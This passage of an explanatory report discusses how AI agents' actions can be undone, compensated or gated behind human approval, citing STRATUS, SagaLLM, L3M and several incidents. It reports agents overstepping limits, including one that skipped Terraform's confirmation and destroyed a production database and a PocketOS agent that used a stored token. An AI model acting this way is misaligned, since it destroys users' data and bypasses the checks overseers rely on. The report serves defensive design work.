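| Retries after undoing each failed repair | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retries without undoing | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

The best of the other agents tested solved six of the 13 problems. Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt, because otherwise it had to repair its own damage as well as the original fault. This is good evidence that undoing helps an agent find a repair, although 13 problems is a small sample. The experiment did not measure how much harm undoing prevented.

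STRATUS solved half of 18 problems from a second set, ITBench, compared with 9.2 per cent for the set's own agent. But it solved eight of them by restarting components, which worked because the test program had introduced faults that vanished after a restart. A wrong setting or a broken disk would still be there. An agent that learned from such a copy of a live service might restart the real one repeatedly without fixing anything.

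### Compensating for steps that cannot be reversed exactly

Some actions have no exact undo but can be followed by another that makes up for them. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt a method that database researchers introduced in 1987 for long tasks. They pair each step T with a compensating step C. If the fourth step fails, the system works backwards through the earlier ones:

T₁, T₂, T₃, failure of T₄, C₃, C₂, C₁

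In one example, an agent has to book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the first hotel and the flight, and pays any cancellation fees. To do this, it needs each company's cancellation rules before it books and a reliable record of what it has already done.

The record matters because language models can lose track of what has already happened. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, a traffic alert at 1 p.m. required a change of plan for a group travelling to a wedding. The new plan from the model DeepSeek R1 had one guest setting out for the airport at about that time, although he had arrived there at 12:40 under the earlier plan. A real agent that made this mistake might cancel a booking it had never made, or fail to cancel one it had. SagaLLM keeps its record outside the model, where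 replanning cannot alter it.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems. They compared the resulting plans qualitatively and reported no success rates. The tests involved no real bookings, so they provide little evidence of how well compensation works after a failure. Kang and colleagues later included an adaptation of SagaLLM's compensation list in their customer-service experiments with POLAR. The adaptation raised the average reward in 7 of 18 combinations of model and company and lowered it in the other 11. These figures measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the adaptation may not fairly represent the original.

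Intermediate steps are also visible to others, even if the agent later compensates for them. While the agent holds the hotel room, another traveller may be turned away, and cancelling the booking later does not help that person.

### Waiting for approval

An agent may not follow a written instruction to ask before it deletes anything. Approval is a dependable safeguard only if the program that carries out the action waits for it. Crane proposes a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

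Railway's own agent similarly puts destructive changes on a list, and none takes effect until the user applies it. In May 2026, danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that this agent had erased a volume while investigating a crash. According to Railway's automated reply, the screenshots showed both the removal and the replacement volume as discarded, so neither change had taken effect. If the reply was right, the safeguard worked and the user had misunderstood what was happening.

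The person approving an action also needs to see what it will do. Terraform can list everything that a command is about to remove, and Grigorev would probably have noticed his production database on such a list. But the agent used an option that skips the confirmation. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, and his agent cannot run commands or write files. This is safer but gives up much of the automation.

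L3M tries to involve a person only when an action needs human attention. An agent may act without asking if the system can undo the action or if a permission limits in advance what the action can affect. Otherwise, the agent first discusses the action with a second model that has no tools. They may find a safer way to do the same job, such as moving a volume instead of deleting it. If they don't, the system asks a person and shows the expected effect instead of a line of code. The system must know in advance what each tool can affect, a requirement similar to that of the reversibility classes described earlier.

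Limiting what an agent can reach does not make its actions reversible. Eisenach and colleagues note that L3M cannot undo a web request, even one to an address that a person has allowed. They therefore add a separate rule that no process that can read private data may also send it.

Approvals take time even when the agent rarely asks for them. Suppose the maintenance agent runs 1,000 commands a day and requests approval for 5 per cent of them. If the administrator spends half a minute on each of the 50 requests, they take 25 minutes. If each request requires finding out what a volume holds, which might take five minutes, they take more than four hours. The administrator would then be under pressure to approve requests without checking.

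### Effects that leave the system

None of these protections can recall an email that someone has read or customer data that an outsider has copied. A refund returns a payment, but may not make up for a bill the customer could not pay in the meantime. A company can hold outgoing messages for an hour, as Railway holds deleted volumes for two days, but the effect is final once the delay ends.

Restoring the company's own data can create new inconsistencies. After Crane restored the three-month-old backup, some recent customers were missing from PocketOS's database, but Stripe, which handled its payments, kept billing them. A full recovery would have to include such outside commitments, which is possible only if someone has recorded them and linked them to the actions that created them.

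There is little research on this kind of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It counts permissions, stored credentials and outside commitments, such as a half-completed purchase, as part of what an agent carries forward. The works focus more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or withdrawing it. The survey calls rollback "the rarest capability", though it does not claim to be exhaustive.

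Their broad definition also matters after an incident, because restoring a database does not change what the agent has stored or what it can access. If PocketOS had recovered its data but left the token in the same file with the same permissions, the agent could have found the token and sent the request again.
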